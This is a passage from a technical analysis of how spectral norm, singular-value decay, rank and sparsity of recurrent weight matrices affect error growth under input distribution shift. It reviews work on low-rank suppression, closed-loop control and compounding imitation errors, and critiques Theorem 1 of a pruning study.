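where $S_1$ and $S_2$ contain the slopes of tanh. Doubling $W_{in}$ and halving $W$ doubles $e_1$ and leaves $e_2$ unchanged, as long as the slopes stay the same. A penalty on the spectral norm of $W$ alone therefore leaves training free to enlarge $W_{in}$ and let in larger errors.

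The input matrix $W_{in}$ also amplifies some directions more than others. Suppose sensor noise has the same variance $s^2$ in every feature. Just before tanh, its covariance is $s^2 W_{in} W_{in}^T$. If $W_{in}$ stretches one direction by 3 and another by 1, the noise has nine times as much variance along the first. With 8 features and 64 hidden units, all new errors lie in a subspace of at most 8 dimensions. If the leading input singular vector $v_1$ of $W$ is orthogonal to that subspace, $W$ cannot stretch a new error by its full spectral norm, however the image changes.

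### The average error for a particular shift

For errors that favour some directions, the average depends on the covariance matrix $C$ of the error. The variance along a unit vector $v$ is $v^T C v$. As before, the squared length of $We$ is the sum of $\sigma_i^2 (v_i^T e)^2$. If the error has mean zero, the mean of $(v_i^T e)^2$ is its variance along $v_i$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|We\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, v_i^T C v_i$$

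If the error has a nonzero mean $\mu$, as it does when every image is darker, each term increases by $\sigma_i^2 (v_i^T \mu)^2$. Setting $C = I/n$ and $\mu = 0$ recovers the formula for random directions.

A matrix with faster singular-value decay can pass on more error than one with slower decay, even if their spectral norms are equal. In an example with two hidden units, the fast-decay matrix has singular values 1 and 0.1, and the slow-decay matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5. The leading input direction is the first axis for the fast-decay matrix and the second axis for the slow-decay matrix. The table gives the root-mean-square error after one multiplication by each matrix, for errors whose mean squared length is 1.

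| Variance along the first and second axis | Fast decay | Slow decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The fast-decay matrix has the same singular values in all three rows. It is slightly better for errors in random directions, much worse for a shift along the first axis, and much better for a shift along the second.

Training may make the unfavourable case common. If a driving network depends on the contrast between lane markings and road, training is likely to map that contrast to directions that $W$ preserves well. Dusk reduces the same contrast, so the resulting error would lie along those directions too. A change in a feature the network ignores, such as sky colour, would more likely lie along directions that $W$ suppresses.

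This can be tested on a trained network without knowing how the shift works. Running the network on a clean recording and on a corrupted copy gives two hidden states at every step, and their difference is the error. Averaging the squared projections of these differences onto each $v_i$ gives the mean squared error along that direction, which is the only measurement required for the formula.

### Constant, slowly changing and independent errors

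The covariance at a single step does not determine how errors add up over time. In the earlier linear example with $W = 0.99I$, errors of length $q$ at each step built up to $100q$ if they were constant and to $7.1q$ if they were independent from step to step. Most real shifts are a mixture of the two. If a tenth of the squared error is constant and the rest is independent, the constant part builds up to $31.6q$ in the same network and the independent part to $6.7q$. The constant part grows from 10% of the squared error at one step to about 96% of the accumulated squared error.

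Blur lies somewhere in between. The error depends on the content of each image, but consecutive video frames look alike, so consecutive errors do too. If the correlation between the errors at two steps is $r$ for neighbouring steps, $r^2$ for steps two apart and so on, and $W = aI$ with $a$ between 0 and 1, the root-mean-square total is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{1-a^2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+ar}{1-ar}}$$

For $a = 0.9$, the total is $2.3q$ at $r = 0$, $7.1q$ at $r = 0.9$, and $10q$ at $r = 1$. A test that adds fresh noise to every frame can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a blurred lens, even if the errors in each frame are just as large.

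### Low-rank suppression

A large singular value can also reduce an error. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, study a network whose state $z$ changes continuously:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Wz + x$$

The term $-z$ makes the state decay by itself, and $x$ is the external input. If the input is constant and the network is stable, the state settles where the right-hand side is zero, which gives

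$$z = (I - W)^{-1} x$$

Let $W = -9uu^T$, where $u$ has length 1. Its spectral norm is 9, and its singular values decay as fast as possible, since all but one are zero. The network responds to any error along $u$ with feedback nine times as strong in the opposite direction. The equation along $u$ becomes $dz/dt = -10z + x$, so an input error of 1 produces a final error of 0.1. $W$ has no effect at right angles to $u$, so an input error of 1 there produces a final error of 1.

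Three matrices with identical decay curves behave very differently:

| Recurrent matrix | Spectral norm | Input error of length 1 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-9uu^T$ | 9 | Along $u$ | 0.1 |
| $0.9uu^T$ | 0.9 | Along $u$ | 10 |
| $9uv^T$, with $u$ and $v$ orthogonal | 9 | Along $v$ | 9.06 |

The matrix with a norm of 0.9 amplifies a constant error tenfold, while one with a norm of 9 reduces it to a tenth. In this setting, the largest amplification is 1 divided by the smallest singular value of $I - W$. That singular value depends on the signs and directions in $W$, which can't be determined from the singular values of $W$.

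Wan and Rosenbaum showed this in a noisier network, with $W$ equal to $-10uu^T$ plus a random matrix. The response to an input along $u$ was more than 11 times smaller than to an input in a random direction. They then gave every unit an independent, slowly varying input. The variance of the response along $u$ was more than 132 times smaller than along a random direction, although the input varied about equally in both directions. They call the effect *low-rank suppression*.

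Their second finding qualifies the claim that fast decay leaves few directions of error. The responses to these inputs occupied nearly as many dimensions as the inputs, even though one singular value of $W$ dominated the rest. The external input enters the state directly as well as through $W$, so weak recurrent connections don't block it. In a plain network, too, each new image adds its error before $W$ acts on it. Singular-value decay in $W$ limits which old errors survive an update, but the current input can still introduce errors in many directions.

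### Which directions the network suppresses

For one multiplication by $W$, the most dangerous error lies along an input singular vector, $v_1$. Low-rank suppression involves the output singular vectors instead. Wan and Rosenbaum split the recurrent matrix into a part with a few large singular values and a random remainder $W_1$. For each large singular value $\sigma_k$, they consider the input

$$x = u_k + \frac{W_1 v_k - v_k}{\sigma_k}$$

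Substituting $z = -v_k/\sigma_k$ into $z = Wz + x$ confirms that this is the steady response. The input has length about 1 and lies close to $u_k$, while the response has length $1/\sigma_k$. A larger singular value therefore suppresses this particular input more strongly.

Suppressing one input doesn't rule out amplifying another. For $W = 9uv^T$ with orthogonal $u$ and $v$, an input along $v$ produces the response $v + 9u$, which has length 9.06. An input of $u - v/9$ produces only $-v/9$, which has length 0.11, because $W$ turns the small correction $-v/9$ into $-u$, which cancels $u$. Without that correction, an input along $u$ passes through unchanged. This suppression is of little practical use, since a real shift is unlikely to include exactly the right correction.

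Whether a few directions dominate the response depends on how the leading output directions overlap with the leading input directions. Wan and Rosenbaum measure this overlap with the matrix $V^T U$, where $U$ contains only the leading output directions and $V$ only the leading input directions. They prove for large networks that if none of the singular values of $V^T U$ is close to zero, no small set of directions dominates the response. If one is close to zero, errors can flow from an input direction $v$ to an output direction $u$ without any opposing feedback. In their simulations, a singular value close to zero always produced a few dominant directions, but they could not prove that it must.

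### Why suppression needs continuous time or small steps

Low-rank suppression with a large norm fails in a plain discrete network. With $W = -9uu^T$ and a constant input error of 1 along $u$, the error under the linear update $z_t = Wz_{t-1} + x$ is 1, −8, 73 and −656. Each correction is nine times the size of the error it responds to, so the error changes sign and grows at every step. In continuous time, the feedback weakens as soon as the error starts to shrink, so it never overshoots.

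A computer approximates the continuous system in steps of length $\Delta$:

$$z_{new} = z + \Delta(-z + Wz + x)$$

Each step multiplies the old error along $u$ by $1 - 10\Delta$, so the error settles only if $\Delta$ is below 0.2. Wan and Rosenbaum used $\Delta = 0.01$ in most of their simulations. Setting $\Delta = 1$ gives the discrete update and the factor of −9. For a symmetric rank-1 matrix $cuu^T$, the discrete update is stable only if $c$ lies between −1 and 1. A constant error along $u$ is then multiplied by $1/(1-c)$, so suppression can at most halve it. The continuous-time system is stable for any $c$ below 1, including large negative values.

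The shift also has to change slowly. Suppose the network's time constant is 1 and an input error oscillates at an angular frequency of 10. With $W = -9uu^T$, the response has an amplitude of 0.071 along $u$ and 0.0995 at right angles to it. The tenfold difference for a constant shift has fallen to a factor of 1.4. At still higher frequencies, the network responds almost equally in all directions.

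These results assume small disturbances around a stable resting state. In a nonlinear network, the relevant matrix is the Jacobian at that state. Wan and Rosenbaum tested this on a model of infections among 637 high school students. An input along the leading output singular vector of the Jacobian produced a response less than a tenth as large as a random input did. An input along the corresponding vector of the contact matrix was not suppressed. Similarly, if many units in a trained tanh network are saturated, the singular vectors of $W$ can be the wrong ones to use.

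### Errors that reach the output

If the next action is $W_{out}h$, an error $e$ in the hidden state $h$ changes it by $W_{out}e$, so an error orthogonal to every row of $W_{out}$ has no immediate effect. It can still affect later actions if $W$ maps it to a vector with a component along at least one of those rows.

Trained networks differ in how their activity relates to these directions. In *aligned* networks, the strongest patterns of activity directly drive the output. In *oblique* networks, most of the activity is nearly orthogonal to the output weights, and a small component produces the output. Small output weights tend to lead to aligned networks, since only strong, well-aligned activity can produce a large enough output. Large output weights tend to lead to oblique networks if training includes noise.

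Large output weights would also amplify noise. During training, oblique networks slowly develop negative feedback that suppresses fluctuations along the output direction, but aligned networks don't. A brief push along the output direction therefore disturbs an oblique network's output strongly at first but has little lasting effect. A push along the direction of the network's strongest activity has a longer-lasting effect. In an aligned network, both pushes disrupt later behaviour about equally.

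A simple form of this feedback adds $-\lambda ww^T$ to $W$, where $w$ is the unit vector along the output direction. In the linear continuous-time network with no other connections, setting $\lambda = 9$ reduces a constant error along $w$ tenfold. It also reduces the variance of rapidly changing noise tenfold, so the typical size of the noise falls by a factor of 3.2. The spectral norm of $W$ rises from 0 to 9, which shows that a network can become more robust to noise at its output even as its spectral norm increases.

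### The joint matrix

In closed loop, the environment has a state $s_t$ of its own, which might contain a car's position and speed. Suppose that both the environment and the network are linear:

$$s_{t+1} = As_t + BW_{out}h_t, \qquad h_{t+1} = Wh_t + W_{in}Ms_{t+1}$$

$A$ describes what the environment does by itself, $B$ describes the effect of the action, and $M$ selects what the sensors measure. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a single update for both states:

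$$\begin{pmatrix} s_{t+1} \\ h_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = P \begin{pmatrix} s_t \\ h_t \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} A & BW_{out} \\ W_{in}MA & W + W_{in}MBW_{out} \end{pmatrix}$$

Errors follow the same update. They decay to zero if the spectral radius of $P$ is below 1, and some grow without limit if it is above 1. The recurrent matrix is only part of one block of $P$, which also includes a term for the hidden state's effect on itself through the action and the sensors.

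A network with all its weights at zero has a spectral norm of 0 and passes on no error in any direction, so it scores perfectly on both measures, although its normalised decay curve is strictly undefined because the largest singular value is 0. In an environment that multiplies its own error by 1.1 at each step, this network never acts, so after 20 steps the error is $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ times its original size.

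If the environment and the network each have one state variable and $B = M = 1$, the weights affect the spectral radius of $P$ only through $W$ and the product $k = W_{out}W_{in}$:

| Environment $A$ | Recurrent weight $W$ | Product $k$ | Spectral radius of $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.77 |

In the third row, the environment and the network would each halve any error alone, but together they make it grow. In the fourth row, $W$ alone would enlarge every error by 20% per step, but feedback through the environment stabilises the combined system.

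A shifted input adds a new error to this loop at every step. Take the environment with $A = 1.1$ and a network with $W = 0$, and let the sensor reading be wrong by $d_t$. The error in the environment then follows

$$s_{t+1} = (1.1 + k)\,s_t + k\,d_t$$

A constant sensor error $d$ leads to a final error of $1.2d$ for $k = -0.6$ and $2d$ for the weaker control, $k = -0.2$. With independent sensor noise, the stronger control has the larger root-mean-square error, at 0.69 times the noise compared with 0.46 times for the weaker control. Stronger control corrects the environment's own errors faster, but it also reacts more strongly to every bad reading. The recurrent matrix is zero in both networks, so its spectral norm and singular-value decay do not indicate which network is more robust to a given shift.

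### Why some tasks need a larger recurrent matrix

Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, use a joint matrix of this kind to study how recurrent networks learn to control a mass on a line. The network must push the mass so that it comes to rest at a target, and at each step it receives the mass's position but not its velocity.

With $W = 0$, the network can respond only to the current position. Apart from zeros, the eigenvalues of $P$ are then

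$$\lambda = 1 \pm \sqrt{W_{out}W_{in}}$$

If the product $W_{out}W_{in}$ is positive, one eigenvalue exceeds 1. If it is negative, the eigenvalues form a complex pair with absolute value $\sqrt{1 + |W_{out}W_{in}|}$, which also exceeds 1. In this case the network pushes the mass towards the target, but the mass is still moving when it gets there, so it overshoots and swings further each time. If the product is zero, the network applies no force, and a mass that starts with some velocity drifts away.

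A network needs some memory to infer velocity from successive positions. Two linear units are enough:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{in} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{out} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first unit holds the current position, and the second a mixture of earlier positions. The nonzero eigenvalues of $P$ are all 0.5, so errors eventually decay quickly. The spectral norm of $W$ is 1.12. Setting $W$ to zero and keeping the other weights reduces this norm to 0 but raises the spectral radius of $P$ to 1.32, which makes the network less robust in this task.

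Two networks can behave identically but have different spectral norms. Suppose the 1 in $W$ is changed to 0.1 and the second output weight from 1 to 10. The second unit's activity becomes ten times smaller, but its weight in the output is ten times larger. A linear network therefore takes exactly the same actions, though the norm of $W$ falls from 1.12 to 0.51. With tanh, the two versions agree only while the units stay near zero. Comparing the norms of two trained networks is therefore risky if their input and output weights are on different scales.

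Ger and Barak's trained networks had 100 tanh units and started with weak recurrent connections. During closed-loop training, the loss first fell as the networks learned to push against the current position. It then plateaued while the recurrent connections grew and the networks began to represent velocity. The plateau ended around when the eigenvalues of $P$ moved inside the unit circle. After training, a single eigenvalue of $W$ stood out from the rest, which Ger and Barak interpret as an approximately rank-1 structure. The experiment shows that a growing $W$ and a nearly rank-1 structure can both come from learning the task, but not that this structure is robust to shifts, because Ger and Barak did not corrupt the inputs.

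### Training in open loop

Ger and Barak also trained an identical network in open loop to copy a teacher that had already mastered the task, giving both networks random inputs that did not depend on their actions. The student's imitation error fell about tenfold over training, but its closed-loop error rose to a sharp peak before falling by a factor of about 10,000. Ger and Barak suggest that the output weights grew too early because open-loop training does not penalise actions that destabilise the environment. They saw a similar peak when networks learned to follow a moving target in two dimensions.

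Imitation learning has the same weakness. A small mistake takes the system to a state that the expert's data doesn't cover, where the next mistake may be larger. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can compound exponentially even when the expert is smooth and the environment is stable with or without the expert.

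Their proof starts from two environments with two state variables. For one choice of their parameter, the environment and expert matrices are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.75 \\ -0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 & -0.75 \\ 0.75 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.875 & 0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad K_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.875 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

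The expert takes the action $K_i s$, which the environment adds to $A_i s$. The demonstrations start on the second axis and stay there, and on that axis both experts and both environments behave identically. The demonstrations therefore contain no information about how to respond to an error on the first axis. Suppose the learner copies the expert on the second axis and responds to an error on the first with an action equal to $a$ times the error. Each step then multiplies the error by $1.5 + a$ in one environment and by $-0.875 + a$ in the other. These factors differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that environment the error grows at least about 31-fold in 20 steps.

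Both environments are stable without any control, so a learner that does nothing would be safe, but it would fail to imitate the expert. The full proof adds a nonlinear function that the learner cannot recover exactly from $n$ demonstrations, which guarantees a small initial error. If $\varepsilon_n$ is the scale of the achievable imitation error and $H$ is the number of steps, the learner's error when it acts in the environment is at least a constant times $1.05^H\varepsilon_n$, up to a ceiling. At 100 steps, the exponential factor is about 130.

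This result covers smooth policies without memory, whose randomness doesn't depend on the state, so it doesn't directly apply to recurrent networks. A second theorem does, because it also covers policies that use their whole history. If the environment may be unstable without the expert, the error can grow as $2^H\varepsilon_n$ up to a ceiling, whatever the learning algorithm. The theorem requires enough state variables, about 30 for 20 steps. It concerns the worst environment in a family, so many real tasks may be easier. But limiting the spectral norm of $W$ can't avoid the worst case, since the theorem covers every possible policy.

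In simulations of a difficult stable system, ordinary imitation performed worse in closed loop as training continued, even though its validation loss fell. Over long runs, random actions did better than all the learned policies because their effects died out in the stable environment. *Action chunking*, in which a policy chooses several actions and carries them out before looking at new inputs, avoided exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the stability of the environment during each chunk. Chunking could be dangerous in an environment that is unstable on its own.

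They also give a condition under which errors stay limited. Suppose that a memoryless policy has Lipschitz constant $L$ and that, in closed loop, the effect of a disturbance after $t$ steps is at most $c\rho^t$ times its original size, with $\rho$ below 1. The extra cost in use is then at most

$$\frac{c\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}$$

times the imitation error. With $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, reducing $L$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers this factor from 30 to 25. Reducing $\rho$ from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it from 30 to 15. A less sensitive policy helps a little by itself, but $\rho$ belongs to the policy and environment together, and a change that lowers $L$ can raise $\rho$.

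The demonstrations can also supply the missing information. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple imitation with smooth policies avoids exponential growth in error if the expert stabilises the environment, the expert visits a broad enough range of states, and the imitation error is small enough. Their bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps. When the actions can influence every part of the state, one way to obtain such data is to add random noise to the expert's actions, so that the demonstrations include recoveries from small errors.

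## How rank and sparsity change the singular values

Before training, Tumma and colleagues choose the rank of each recurrent matrix and the fraction of its connections to remove. They expect these choices to affect the spectral norm and the singular-value decay, which they do not set directly. For the starting weights, we can check most of this expectation using only algebra and random matrix theory.

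### Building a low-rank, sparse matrix

The construction, written $W(r,s)$, has four steps:

1. Draw a random $n \times n$ matrix and compute its singular value decomposition.
2. Keep the $r$ largest singular values $\Sigma_r$ and their directions $U_r$ and $V_r$. Form two factors, $W_1 = U_r\Sigma_r^{1/2}$ and $W_2 = \Sigma_r^{1/2}V_r^T$.
3. Draw a mask $M$ of the same size as $W$, in which each entry is 0 with probability $s$ and 1 otherwise.
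4. Multiply the product of the factors by the mask, entry by entry:

$$W(r,s) = (W_1 W_2) \odot M$$

Here $r$ is the rank, not the stable rank. Training changes $W_1$ and $W_2$ but not the mask. In gated networks, every recurrent matrix is parameterized this way.

The two factors contain $2nr$ parameters, which is 640 for $n = 64$ and $r = 5$, compared with 4,096 in the full matrix. Masking a factored matrix at $s = 0.5$ sets about half of the 4,096 connections to zero, but training still adjusts all 640 parameters. In a full-rank network, which has no factors, the same mask halves the number of trainable parameters. Tumma and colleagues chose ranks and sparsities with roughly matching parameter counts. For example, rank 16 gives 2,048 parameters, about as many as remain when half of the full matrix is removed.

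The product $W_1W_2$ can never exceed rank $r$, but the masked matrix can. A 2 by 2 example shows how:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\to\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 2×2 matrix of ones has rank 1 and singular values 2 and 0. Setting one entry to zero raises the rank to 2 and changes the singular values to 1.62 and 0.62. The decay is slower because the second value rises from 0 to 38% of the first. But the largest error falls from 2 to 1.62, and the root-mean-square error falls from 1.41 to 1.22.

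### Theorem 1

Tumma and colleagues consider two kinds of random start. In one, every entry is an independent draw from a uniform distribution between $-\sqrt{3/n}$ and $\sqrt{3/n}$, which has variance $1/n$. In the other, the matrix is a random orthogonal matrix. Their Theorem 1, which also appears in the published version, makes four statements about these starts:

| | As sparsity rises | As rank rises |
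|---|---|---|
| Spectral radius | Falls (independent entries) | Rises (orthogonal) |
| Spectral norm | Falls (independent entries) | Stays the same (both starts) |

The theorem is stated for $W(r,s)$ in general, but the proofs cover only masked full-rank matrices and unmasked low-rank ones, not matrices that are both low-rank and masked.

The proofs for sparsity use two limit laws for large matrices. The entries are independent with mean zero, so a mask lowers their variance from $1/n$ to $(1-s)/n$ and leaves them independent. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a matrix with independent, mean-zero entries of variance $v$ spread evenly over a disc of radius $\sqrt{nv}$, so the spectral radius is $\sqrt{1-s}$. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the squared singular values fill the interval from 0 to $4(1-s)$, so the spectral norm is $2\sqrt{1-s}$. Both laws locate only the bulk of the values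 and allow a few outliers, but other theorems rule these out for entries like the ones here.

Simulations by Tumma and colleagues match both formulas well as $s$ varies. *The impact of sparsity in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (Herbert and Ostojic, 2022) finds the same factor of $\sqrt{1-s}$ for the spectral radius with Gaussian entries, and its simulations with 1,000 units agree.

In a large, full-rank weight matrix initialised with independent entries, removing half of the connections at random lowers the spectral radius from 1 to 0.71 and the spectral norm from 2 to 1.41. All the other singular values shrink by the same factor, so sparsity lowers the spectral norm without changing the normalised decay curve.

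Rank doesn't affect the norm of either start, because cutting a matrix to rank $r$ always keeps its largest singular value.

### The spectral radius of a truncated orthogonal matrix

The remaining claim is that the spectral radius of an orthogonal initialization rises with rank and, for large $n$, is $\sqrt\mu$, where $\mu = r/n$ is the fraction of the rank that remains.

All singular values of an orthogonal matrix $Q$ are 1, so its singular value decomposition is not unique and the choice of "top $r$ directions" is arbitrary. Tumma and colleagues use the simplest decomposition, $Q = Q\,I\,I$, with $U = Q$ and $V = I$. Keeping $r$ directions then means keeping the first $r$ columns of $Q$ and setting the others to zero. The nonzero eigenvalues of the result are those of its top-left $r \times r$ block. Any other decomposition gives the same distribution of eigenvalues, because $Q$ is equally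 likely to have any orientation.

To finish the proof, they cite a result that the eigenvalues of this block have mean $\sqrt\mu$ and a variance that vanishes as $n$ grows. That is a misreading. Życzkowski and Sommers, in *Truncations of random unitary matrices*, do derive a quantity with this mean and this vanishing variance, but it is the length of one column of the block. The eigenvalues do not gather at $\sqrt\mu$. They fill a whole disc, and their absolute values $x$ have the density

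$$p(x) = \left(\frac{1}{\mu} - 1\right)\frac{2x}{(1-x^2)^2} \qquad \text{for } x < \sqrt\mu$$

and zero beyond. At $\mu = 1/4$ the disc ends at 0.5, but half of the eigenvalues lie within 0.38 of the centre. The conclusion survives the mistake, because the spectral radius depends only on the outermost eigenvalue and the disc ends at $\sqrt\mu$.

Życzkowski and Sommers derived this density for unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of orthogonal ones. *Eigenvalue rigidity for truncations of random unitary matrices* (2019) uses the same disc. Życzkowski and Sommers only simulated the orthogonal case, and their results differed clearly from the unitary case at size 16 but approached it at larger sizes. *Truncations of Random Orthogonal Matrices* (Khoruzhenko, Sommers and Życzkowski, 2010) gave an exact formula for the orthogonal case. Some eigenvalues of a truncated orthogonal matrix are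 real and the others come in complex pairs. For large matrices with $\mu$ fixed below 1, the density of both kinds cuts off at $\sqrt\mu$.

With 64 units, the formula gives a radius of 0.28 for rank 5, 0.50 for rank 16 and 0.65 for rank 27. The formula is unreliable at rank 1, where the only nonzero eigenvalue is a single entry of $Q$, which has an average size of about 0.1 and varies a lot from draw to draw.

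In a linear network with the rank-5 matrix, an error therefore shrinks to about 28% of its length per step in the long run, although a single update can leave its length unchanged.

### The experiments start from orthogonal matrices

Tumma and colleagues use orthogonal initialization in all the experiments they present. They report that networks initialized with a lower spectral norm tend to have a lower one after training, which favours orthogonal initialization. They mention that independent initialization gave worse results but don't show those results.

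They also wanted every architecture to start alike, but the standard software initializes them differently. By default, the CfC's entries were drawn independently from a uniform distribution. For LSTMs, TensorFlow places the four recurrent matrices side by side and draws them as a single matrix with orthonormal rows. Each row has length 1 across all four blocks, so the average squared singular value of a block is 1/4 instead of 1. Drawing each recurrent matrix separately removes this difference.

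The theorem's statements about sparsity cover only matrices with independent entries. The entries of an orthogonal matrix constrain one another, so the two limit laws don't apply directly. Tumma and colleagues say that the unproven cases follow the same trends as the proven ones. Yet in their own simulations, as sparsity $s$ increases, the norm of a masked orthogonal matrix first rises from 1 and later falls towards $2\sqrt{1-s}$, so light pruning makes the worst one-step error larger.

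### Conflicting statements about decay

Theorem 1 does not cover decay, so for that Tumma and colleagues rely on plots of the starting spectra. Their descriptions of the plots contradict one another:

| Where | Effect of more sparsity | Effect of lower rank |
|---|---|---|
| Theory section of the paper | Slower decay | Slower decay |
| Discussion of robustness, one sentence | Faster decay | Slower decay |
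| Discussion of robustness, next sentence | Slower decay | Faster decay |
| Appendix on starting spectra | Slower decay | Faster decay |
| Caption to the plots of trained spectra | Slower decay | Faster decay |
| Conference slides | Faster decay | Slower decay |

The normalised curve of an unmasked orthogonal matrix cut to rank $r$ is 1 for the first $r$ places and 0 afterwards, so a lower rank means an earlier drop. The appendix is therefore right about rank, and the slides are wrong as worded. The slides and the odd sentence in the discussion would both be correct if "rate of decay" meant the number of directions that pass through, which rises with rank and, in low-rank matrices, with sparsity. The confusion most likely comes from mixing up this number with the rate of decay, which moves in the opposite direction.

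The appendix reading is also the only one that fits the paper's argument that low rank helps under distribution shift because it speeds decay, while sparsity doesn't help because it slows decay. But the appendix reading can't hold for sparsity at every rank, because a full-rank orthogonal matrix has a flat decay curve, which a sparsity mask can't make any flatter.

### Why a mask slows decay in one matrix and creates it in another

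A mask does two things to a matrix $P$. It keeps each entry with probability $1-s$, so the masked entry has mean $(1-s)P_{ij}$ and variance $s(1-s)P_{ij}^2$. *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* uses the same mean and variance for sparse connections of fixed strength. Written for the whole matrix, the split is

$$P \odot M = (1-s)P + E$$

where the entries of $E$ have mean zero and are independent of one another once $P$ is fixed. The mask thus shrinks the original matrix and adds noise.

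Herbert and Ostojic used this split to study eigenvalues. Tumma and colleagues generalised their construction from rank 1 to any rank and from fixed to trainable weights. An unmasked rank-1 matrix has at most one nonzero eigenvalue. Masking multiplies that eigenvalue by $1-s$, and the noise adds a cloud of small eigenvalues around zero. The cloud's radius is proportional to $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, so it is widest at $s = 0.5$. Herbert and Ostojic conclude that the network's low-dimensional behaviour survives even heavy pruning. However, their simulated matrices had up to a few thousand rows, and the noise matters more in a network with 64 units.

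Singular values behave similarly. If $P$ has rank 5, the shrunken part $(1-s)P$ still acts in five directions, while $E$ acts in all 64. The 59 singular values that were zero become small positive numbers, and the decay slows. This happens only if the five directions are spread over many units. If $V = I$, as in the proof's decomposition, the product has only five nonzero columns, so no mask can raise its rank above 5.

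If $P$ is a full orthogonal matrix, the shrunken part has 64 equal singular values. Noise strengthens some directions and weakens others, so a flat singular-value curve starts to fall.

### Slower decay with smaller errors

The effect on the average error needs no random matrix theory. Each squared entry survives with probability $1-s$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|P \odot M\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j} (1-s)P_{ij}^2 = (1-s)\,\|P\|_F^2$$

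The root-mean-square error after one update is the Frobenius norm divided by $\sqrt n$, so a mask with sparsity $s$ multiplies the error by about $\sqrt{1-s}$. This holds for every matrix, however the mask changes its singular-value decay.

For an orthogonal start with $n = 64$, rank 5 and $s = 0.5$, the squared Frobenius norm falls from 5 to about 2.5, and the average error falls from 0.28 to 0.20. The spectral norm also falls. The masked matrix is the sum of a shrunken part, which has norm 0.5, and noise. The noise has an average variance of $s(1-s)r/n^2 \approx 0.0003$ per entry, and a random matrix with independent entries of this variance has norm $2\sqrt{s(1-s)r/n} \approx 0.28$. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the masked matrix has norm at most about 0.78. The true value is probably nearer 0.6, because the strongest directions of the noise rarely coincide with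 the five original directions.

In the full-rank case the noise is much stronger, since its norm grows with the square root of the rank while the norm of the shrunken part stays at $1-s$. This explains the non-monotonic norm. Tumma and colleagues leave its exact form to future work, but the standard formula for an orthogonal matrix plus independent noise gives, for large $n$,

$$\|Q \odot M\|^2 \approx s(1-s)\,\frac{(a+3)^3}{8(a+1)}, \qquad a = \sqrt{\frac{8}{s} - 7}$$

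The right-hand side approaches 1 as $s$ goes to 0 and $4(1-s)$ as $s$ goes to 1. Both limits agree with the simulations. In between, the norm rises to about 1.41 at $s = 0.25$ and drops below 1 only after the mask has removed about 74% of the connections.

The table compares three initializations of a 64-unit network before and after applying a mask with $s = 0.5$. The masked values are calculated from large-matrix formulas, not taken from published findings.

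| Start | Average error | Spectral norm | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, cut to rank 5 | 0.28 → 0.20 | 1 → about 0.6 | 5 → about 7 |
| Orthogonal, full rank | 1 → 0.71 | 1 → about 1.3 | 64 → about 19 |
| Independent entries, full rank | 1 → 0.71 | 2 → about 1.4 | 16 → 16 |

The mask moves the stable rank of both orthogonal initial matrices towards 16, the value for a matrix of pure noise. The singular values therefore decay more slowly in the rank-5 matrix and faster in the full-rank one. With a mask, the spectral norm also increases with rank, from about 0.6 at rank 5 to about 1.3 at full rank. This agrees with the slides but not with Theorem 1, which describes the norm as constant.

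These numbers weaken Tumma and colleagues' explanation of the difference between the two kinds of pruning. They argue that sparsity slows decay, so an error expands in more directions and has a larger effect. At the start of training, a mask on the rank-5 matrix does let errors through in more directions, but it reduces both the average error and the worst one. A mask on the full-rank matrix speeds up the decay, contrary to their argument, and enlarges the worst error.

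Their argument is stronger if the comparison accounts for the matrices' norms, because the mask weakens whatever the hidden state stores as well as the random error. For a state along a leading direction of the rank-5 matrix, the mask lowers the ratio of state to random error from 3.6 to about 3. If training scaled the masked matrix uniformly back up to a norm of 1, the average error would be about 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the unmasked matrix. Slower decay in a masked low-rank network therefore becomes a disadvantage only if training restores the norm that the mask reduced.

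## Game and locomotion agents tested with corrupted observations

Training changes the singular values of the recurrent matrices, so calculations on the initial weights can't show whether a low spectral norm or fast singular-value decay makes a network robust. Tumma and colleagues trained networks to imitate expert agents in three simulated environments, corrupted some of the observations and recorded the rewards. They calculated the trained networks' spectra in only one of the environments.

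### Learning from 100 expert runs

Two of the environments are Atari games: Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine, and Alien, in which the player moves through a maze. The third, HalfCheetah, is a simulated two-legged body that has to run. The experts in the games were deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the future reward of each action. The HalfCheetah expert learned by proximal policy optimisation, which improves a policy in small steps. Each expert produced 100 runs of observations and actions.

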